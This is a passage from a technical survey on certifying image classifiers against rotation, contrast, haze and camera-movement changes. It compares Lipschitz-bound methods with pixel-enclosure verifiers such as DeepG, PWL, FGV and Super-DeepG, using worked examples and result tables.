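Similar products give a second upper bound and two lower bounds. Where a pixel's source position may cross a grid line, the range [a, b] must contain the slopes from both cells, as in DeepJ. The final norm is simpler because each score has one slope instead of 784.

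These additions would combine DeepJ's handling of interpolation with a tighter analysis of the network, but they cannot remove uncertainty in the pixel slopes. DeepJ's results for very narrow ranges suggest that its rotation code gives ranges for r that are far too wide. If so, that needs fixing first.

### Second derivatives

A bound on the second derivative limits how much the slope can vary. If g is smooth and |g″| is at most M on a range of width w with midpoint m, the slope at any point in that range differs from g′(m) by at most M · w/2.

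Suppose the slope of a score is x(x − 1) and x lies in [0.4, 0.5]. The true range of the slope is [−0.25, −0.24], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.30, −0.20]. The second derivative of the score, 2x − 1, gives a tighter bound. Its absolute value is at most 0.2, and x is at most 0.05 from the midpoint, so the slope stays within 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of its midpoint value, −0.2475. The resulting range, [−0.2575, −0.2375], is a fifth as wide as the one from interval arithmetic. Halving the width of the interval for x cuts this range's excess width over the true range to about a quarter, while the excess from interval arithmetic falls only by about half.

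The sign of the second derivative can be even more useful. If the second derivative's range excludes 0, the slope rises throughout or falls throughout, so it is steepest at one end. Computing the ordinary derivative at each end then gives the exact local Lipschitz constant. In the toy network, the slope of the second score falls steadily from −0.385 to −0.427 before the light pixel turns white. Proving that it falls throughout would give the exact constant, 0.427, without splitting.

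The general construction by Laurel and colleagues computes such bounds by carrying second derivatives along with values and first derivatives. This takes one pass for one parameter and three passes for two. They tested second derivatives on a small SoftPlus network with five inputs to explain how the inputs interact, not to bound a Lipschitz constant. Zonotopes gave ranges up to seven times narrower than intervals did, but took about twice as long.

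Kinks limit this approach because the slope jumps there, so no finite M exists, and ignoring the jump makes the bound false. For the rotated pixel with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in successive rows, the second derivative is below 1 in absolute value on both sides of the grid line near 5.7 degrees. Applying the formula between 5 and 6 degrees while ignoring the kink would give a bound of about 2, but the true constant is 6.96.

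The method remains valid on pieces without kinks. For a network with smooth activations, the only kinks under rotation come from grid lines, and a program can compute in advance the angles where these kinks occur. But a whole digit can have thousands of kinks. ReLU networks add more, at angles that depend on the weights.

### Work since 2024

Recent work, such as Splittgerber's exact method and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, has mostly improved bounds for the network alone. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* notes that computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete, so upper bounds remain the practical choice for large networks. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) lists other approaches, which use integer programming or polynomial optimisation.

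The line of work behind Pasado has moved towards graphics. *Abstract Interpretation for Automatic Differentiation* (2024), a position paper, reports improving precision by orders of magnitude for coordinate networks, which take a position as input.

It remains unclear whether anyone has used one of these tighter methods on a network composed with rotation or clipped contrast.

### More pieces or a richer relaxation

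The first step is to compare the certified bound with the largest slope found at a few hundred sampled rotation angles or contrast values. If the two are close, tightening the bound isn't worth the effort. If the gap is large, computing a bound for the perturbation alone shows whether the bound is already loose for the pixel values, before they enter the network. If it is, rewriting the perturbation's formula or treating unchanging pixels as constants may help more than any new method for bounding the network.

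With one parameter and a smooth function, splitting the range is the simplest choice because it needs no new code. Once the pieces are narrow enough, halving their width roughly halves the excess, but it also doubles the work. On the network with 4,106 neurons, one zonotope pass takes about as long as five interval passes. The two methods give similar bounds on pieces of width 0.001, but covering haze levels up to 0.1 with pieces that narrow would take 100 interval passes, or about 12 seconds per image. A zonotope pass over the whole range takes 0.58 seconds, and a user can then split the range if the bound is still too large.

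A richer relaxation is more attractive in three situations:

- The network is deep. The gap between intervals and zonotopes grew from 6-fold to 216-fold when two layers were added.
- There are two or more parameters, so that the number of pieces multiplies.
- The perturbation is expensive. For rotation, interpolation takes most of DeepJ's time, and every extra piece repeats it. A better relaxation of the network layers needs the interpolation only once.

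How to handle a kink depends on whether its position is known. When contrast changes, each pixel clips at a contrast level that can be computed directly from its grey value, so a program can split the range there and use only the formula that applies on each side. The position of a kink from a ReLU deep in the network is unknown, but splitting the range into narrow pieces confines the uncertainty to a small part of it. With a single parameter, this also works better than branching on neurons, because one split in the range of angles can determine the state of many ReLUs at once. In the piece that still contains the kink, only a relaxation that tracks relationships between variables can reduce the remaining overestimate.

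## Certifying the classification by bounding only the image transformation

A bound for each rotated pixel is enough to prove that a rotation leaves the predicted class unchanged, without a Lipschitz bound for the network's scores. DeepG, a 2019 tool by Balunović and colleagues, uses such pixel bounds to enclose all rotated versions of an image in a simple region, then passes that region to an ordinary verifier. DeepG's successors mainly make the region tighter or faster to compute.

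### Enclosing one pixel between two lines

For each pixel, DeepG finds two linear functions of the angle, one that never rises above the pixel's value and one that never falls below it. The pixel from the rotation example, with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 in successive rows, shows how this works. Between 0 and 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees), its value is 1 − 2 sin θ up to the grid line at about 0.1 radians and 1.5 − 7 sin θ after it. The upper line takes three steps:

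1. Fit a line to sampled angles. At 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2 radians, the pixel's values are 1, 0.900, 0.454 and 0.109. Of all lines that lie on or above these four points, DeepG takes the one with the smallest average gap, which is 1.123 − 4.461θ. This is not yet an upper bound. At 0.1 radians the line gives 0.677, but the pixel's value is 0.800, because no sample fell near the kink.
2. Bound the Lipschitz constant of the gap r(θ), the line minus the pixel's value. The pixel's slope lies between −6.97 and −1.98 per radian, so the slope of the gap is at most L = 2.51 in absolute value.
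3. Shift the line. On a piece of the range, r can't fall more than L times the half-width below its value at the midpoint:

min r ≥ r(midpoint) − L × half-width.

For the whole range, this gives −0.123 − 2.51 × 0.1 = −0.374, so raising the line by 0.374 would make it valid. Cutting the range in two allows a much smaller shift. The midpoints are then 0.05 and 0.15, where the line touches the curve and r is 0, so r is at least −2.51 × 0.05 = −0.126. Raising the line by 0.126 gives the upper bound 1.249 − 4.461θ. This shift is barely more than the smallest valid one, 0.124.

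The same steps give a lower line of about 0.995 − 4.453θ. The two lines are about 0.25 apart, whereas a plain range for the pixel would have to cover 0.109 to 1.

DeepG repeatedly splits the piece of the range with the worst limit, instead of cutting the range into equal pieces, until the result is within a chosen tolerance of the true worst violation. In their example, Balunović and colleagues fit the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ to five angles φ between 0 and 45 degrees. At φ = 0 this line is above the pixel value for white, so it can't be a lower bound. The search finds a violation of 0.08, and with 0.02 added for the tolerance, the line drops to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

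The lines approach the tightest possible ones as the number of samples grows and the tolerance shrinks, but the method certifies nearly as many images with rough settings. For rotation by up to 2 degrees combined with scaling by up to 5%, it certified 96.5% of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, and computing the lines took 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it certified 98.2%, and computing the lines took 46 seconds.

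### From the pixels to the predicted class

The verifier works backwards from the margin to the pixels, as described earlier, and then replaces each pixel with one of its two lines. The result is a linear function of the angle, so its smallest value is at one end of the range.

Suppose the verifier has found that the margin is at least 0.5 + x₁ − x₂, and that both pixels lie between 0.2 + 2θ and 0.25 + 2θ for angles θ from 0 to 0.2 radians. Using the lower line for x₁ and the upper line for x₂ gives a margin of at least 0.45. Using only each pixel's overall range, [0.2, 0.65], would guarantee only 0.05, because the ranges don't capture that both pixels brighten together as θ increases.

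If the smallest margin is positive, the class is the same at every angle in the range. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains images that no rotation produces.

Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on 100 images from each dataset and counted only those that the network classified correctly before the transformation. With DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, DeepG certified 87.8% of these images on both datasets, for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction on MNIST and up to 10 degrees on CIFAR10. With plain ranges for the pixels, the shares were 7.1% on MNIST and 28.4% on CIFAR10.

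These results depend heavily on how the networks learned. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST design in several ways and tried to certify it for shifts of up to two pixels in each direction:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| With worst-case pixel noise | 98.9% | 20.2% |
| With shifted images | 99.0% | 46.5% |
| With both | 99.1% | 77.0% |

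Pixel noise helps because the verifier treats the space between the two lines much like noise in the pixel. The networks in the rotation tests were trained both ways, with rotated images instead of shifted ones.

DeepG also works with larger networks, although the verifier is slow on them. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees. For each image, computing the lines took 25 seconds and running the verifier took another 528 seconds.

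### Bounds with a bend

A single upper line fits the example pixel poorly because the curve bends at the grid line. PWL, the tool of Batten and colleagues, uses several lines for each bound. At each point, the upper bound is the smallest of the upper lines and the lower bound is the largest of the lower lines. For the example pixel, two upper lines with slopes of about −2 and −7 follow the curve almost exactly, which changes the enclosure from a strip to a triangle with half the area. Further lower lines wouldn't help here, because the largest of several lines can only bend upwards and this curve bends downwards. In general, more lines bring the enclosure closer to the convex hull of the curve, but the enclosure can't be smaller than the hull.

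PWL fits each line on its own part of the range while requiring it to hold at all sampled angles. It then shifts the bounds using a proven Lipschitz constant, as DeepG does. Its last step uses VENUS, a mixed-integer solver that represents ReLUs with on-off variables, much as LipMIP does. Given enough time, VENUS determines exactly whether the network classifies every image in the enclosure correctly. It can also restrict each pixel to values between 0 and 1, which is useful because the upper line in the example starts at 1.249.

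The second line helps most when the range of angles is wide. Batten and colleagues tested a convolutional MNIST network on 50 images without splitting the range, and allowed 30 minutes per query. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, VENUS certified 20% of the images with single lines and 48% with two. For small shifts, it certified 0% with single lines and 32% with two.

On narrower ranges, the solver contributes more than the extra line does. For one of DeepG's CIFAR10 networks, under rotation and shearing by up to 2 degrees and 2%, DeepG certified 54.2%, while VENUS certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two. On DeepG's MNIST network, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8%, and VENUS certified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with two.

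### Very narrow ranges and training to match

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach. Its verifier, FGV, gives each pixel a plain range of values and carries these ranges through the network with interval arithmetic. It makes up for the lost precision by splitting the range of angles into very many pieces.

A graphics processor can do this quickly because the interpolation weights depend on the angles and the pixel positions, but not on the image. FGV computes the weights once for each piece and reuses them for a whole batch of images. Typically more than 99% of the weights are 0, so FGV stores only the nonzero weights.

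The speed makes it possible to use the verifier during training. Certified Geometric Training, or CGT, draws a random angle for each batch and computes score ranges over a narrow interval around it. It then forms the worst case, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The network learns to minimise

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss),

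where κ is between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between accuracy and certifiability. The network thus learns weights for which interval arithmetic stays precise.

FGV certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees on a CGT-trained network, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. On CIFAR10, it certified 63.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, taking 0.47 seconds per image. Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict a steering angle from a road scene. With ordinary training, the certified average error under rotations of up to 2 degrees was 98 degrees, which is too large to be useful. CGT reduced it to 8 degrees and also reduced the average error on unrotated images from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

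FGV does much worse on networks without this training. Cohen and colleagues ran it on DeepG's CIFAR10 network for rotations of up to 10 degrees:

| Width of each piece | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| 0.0002° | 19% | 5.4 s |
| 0.00002° | 23% | 44 s |
| 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |

Cohen and colleagues do not explain why the share levels off. With exact arithmetic, it should keep rising as the pieces narrow, because the pixel ranges shrink towards single values. Rounding is a possible cause, since over the narrowest pieces even a corner pixel's source position moves by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is smaller than the spacing between single-precision numbers near the position's value.

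### Closed formulas on a graphics processor

DeepG's lines are precise but slow to compute because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and then splits the range step by step. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues presented in April 2026, replaces both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The best line touches at least one sampled point, because otherwise moving it closer would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG's formula for the fit therefore considers each sampled point in turn. In the example, an upper line through the sample at 0.05 radians must have a slope of at most −2.0 to stay above the sample on its left, and at least −4.461 to stay above those on its right. The average gap changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is one of these two limits. The average sampled angle, 0.1, lies to the right of the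 point, so the steeper slope is better. This gives the same line as before, 1.123 − 4.461θ. After trying all sampled points, Super-DeepG keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

For the shift, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal pieces and applies the midpoint formula to all of them in one pass. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L × width / (2ε).

On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues use L = 29 per radian. For a range of 1 degree and a tolerance of 0.001, this requires about 250 pieces.

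Super-DeepG splits the rotation range at two levels. It cuts the range into intervals, such as 60 intervals of 1 degree, and runs the verifier once on each. The 250 pieces lie inside one interval and are used only to compute the shift, so they need no extra verifier runs.

The table gives results for DeepG's networks on MNIST and CIFAR10, and for a network on TinyImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes. Each share is computed over the first 100 test images, including those the network misclassifies without rotation.

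| Network and rotation range | Tool | Interval | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 1° | 98% | 211 s |
| | Super-DeepG, 10 samples | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 2,390 s |
| | Super-DeepG, 1,000 samples | 1° | 65% | 7.6 s |
| | Super-DeepG, 10 samples | 1° | 65% | 1.9 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 18% | 3.7 s |

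The networks classify 98%, 74% and 59% of the unrotated images correctly, so on MNIST every correctly classified image was certified. On the TinyImageNet network, which was not trained for geometric changes, FGV reached 10% and ran out of memory with narrower intervals.

Hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed. DeepG has no version for graphics processors, so Cohen and colleagues ran it on an older 20-core processor and ran Super-DeepG on a V100 graphics card. They note that DeepG ran more slowly than its own paper reported. When Yang and colleagues ran DeepG on a newer machine, it took 78 seconds per CIFAR10 image to certify the same 65%, although their settings may have differed.

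Narrower intervals improve the results more than more precise lines do. With intervals of 6 degrees on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% and PWL 91%, according to PWL's published results. With intervals of 1 degree, Super-DeepG reached 98% and was still far faster than PWL, which took 28 seconds per image. Most pixel curves are almost straight over 1 degree, so a second line adds little. The comparison is inexact because Batten and colleagues describe their test as ten intervals of 3 degrees, which would cover only half of the range from −30 to 30 degrees.

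Super-DeepG's Lipschitz constant L needs checking because it comes from PWL's code. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) rewrote PWL, adding angles that its search for the steepest slope had omitted and correcting half-pixel offsets in the slopes. If L is too small, the shift is too small and the lines may not enclose the pixel. The Super-DeepG paper does not discuss this problem. If the omitted angles are those where a source coordinate moves fastest in the middle of an interval, L would be at most 0.004% too small for intervals of 1 degree. An error in the offsets could have a larger effect.

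### Why a bound on the pixels is enough

A loose Lipschitz bound matters much less in DeepG than in DeepJ. For a rotated pixel, the constant is at most a few tens per radian, while DeepJ's average bounds for the scores start at around 100,000. The pixel constant L affects only the size of the shift, and it adds at most 0.001 when L = 29 and an interval of 1 degree is split into 250 pieces. If L were ten times too large, ten times as many pieces would give the same precision, and each extra piece requires only one more evaluation of the pixel formula. But in the test that compares the margin with 2 · L · d, an L that is ten times too large makes the certified angle ten times smaller.

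The verifier also bounds the margin itself instead of its steepest slope. Suppose the margin is 5, and one score changes by 1 within a tenth of a degree and then stays constant. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 573 per radian, and the margin test certifies at most 0.25 degrees. With a direct bound, the verifier only has to show that the margin never falls below 4, however suddenly the score changes.

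A certificate from DeepG or its successors covers a fixed range of angles, and a different range requires another run. It does not give the rate at which the scores change, show whether a score rises or falls with the angle, or provide a constant for comparing the sensitivity of two networks. Obtaining this information still requires bounding the derivative of the whole composition.

The published figures don't measure how much better one approach is than the other. DeepJ's networks had ordinary training, while DeepG's were trained on rotated images and worst-case pixel noise. The two sets of networks also have different designs, and Cohen and colleagues did not include DeepJ in their comparison. A fair test would run Super-DeepG on DeepJ's six networks, or run DeepJ on DeepG's networks.

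### Contrast, brightness and camera movement

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied haze, blur and contrast changes, using the same clipped contrast formula as Laurel and colleagues. Their tool searches for the lowest level of each change at which a network misclassifies an image. For contrast and blur, it tests only individual levels, so it can miss a failure at a lower level.

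For haze, DeepCert can also give a proof. Each pixel is a linear function of the haze level, so DeepCert doesn't need to approximate the image. Paterson and colleagues added the level as a variable to Marabou, a solver for networks with ReLUs, and used it to check whether any level up to a given maximum changes the class. They did this for 30 images of speed-limit signs and two small networks. In all 30 cases, the proven threshold matched the one found by testing.

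The proofs also showed that resistance to pixel noise is a poor predictor of resistance to haze. For one sign, both networks failed at a noise level of 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

Marabou could in principle check contrast in the same way, after the change of parameter from α to β described earlier.

DeepG and FGV handle contrast and brightness together with geometric changes. Unlike DeepG, FGV also clips the resulting pixel values. One MNIST test combined scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, contrast changes of up to 5% and brightness changes of up to 0.01. DeepG certified 34% of the images on its own network, and FGV certified 92.6% on a CGT-trained one. In a similar test on CIFAR10 with smaller changes, DeepG certified 43.0% and FGV certified 42.3%.

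The more recent *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers larger brightness changes, with ranges from 80–120% to 50–150% of the original, as well as motion blur. It checks the networks in less than a second with α-β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. These networks control a vehicle instead of classifying images, so the results are not directly comparable with the certified shares above.

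Durand and colleagues extended PWL to camera movements. If the camera turns or shifts while it views a flat surface, such as a road sign, a formula gives each pixel's source position, and the fit, the Lipschitz constant and the shift work as before. The formula divides by a quantity related to depth, which reaches 0 at some angle. The range must exclude that angle, because the source position has no Lipschitz constant over a range that includes it. In their tests, that angle was always at least 72 degrees from the original view.

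The certified shares were low. When the camera turned to one side by up to 5 degrees, the tool certified 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR10 images and no images of traffic signs. On MNIST, the share rose to 76% for turns of up to 1 degree and fell to 0% for turns of up to 10 degrees. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, which was not trained for robustness, the tool certified 16% of images when the camera shifted by up to 10 centimetres and 1% when it rotated by up to 1 degree.

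### When the Lipschitz constant is only an estimate

The midpoint formula could also bound the margin directly as a function of the angle, without enclosing the pixels. This would require a Lipschitz constant for the composition of the image transformation and the network, and the constants that have been proven are too large. Some tools estimate the constant from samples instead, so their bounds are not guaranteed.

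*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which runs the network at selected angles and computes the slopes of the margin between them. It uses the largest slope as the Lipschitz constant, but this is only a lower bound on the true constant. Suppose the margin is 2 at every angle GeoRobust tries but drops to −1 between 7.0 and 7.1 degrees. Every measured slope is 0, so GeoRobust estimates a Lipschitz constant of 0, calculates that the margin never falls below 2, and wrongly certifies the image.

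GeoRobust also applies its limit only to the part of the range around the lowest margin found so far, so it can miss a failure elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the worst angle if the network is Lipschitz, but the number of steps this may take depends on the true Lipschitz constant, which they do not know.

GeoRobust is fast and needs no access to the network's weights. On CIFAR10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, it took 0.72 seconds per image and reported a verified accuracy of 74.8%, the same as checking a dense grid of angles. This match shows that GeoRobust is good at finding failures, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust on those 74.8% of images, because a grid can miss failures too.

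Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, are more explicit about this risk. Their tool, H²V, maps several parameters onto a single curve that fills the parameter space, and estimates a Hölder constant along it. A Hölder constant is like a Lipschitz constant, but limits the change in the output by a power of the distance instead of the distance itself. The tool works on networks as large as ResNet152 and on vision transformers. They give conditions under which its results are provably correct and acknowledge that the results may be wrong otherwise. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, but these tests don't prove that the results are always correct outside those conditions.
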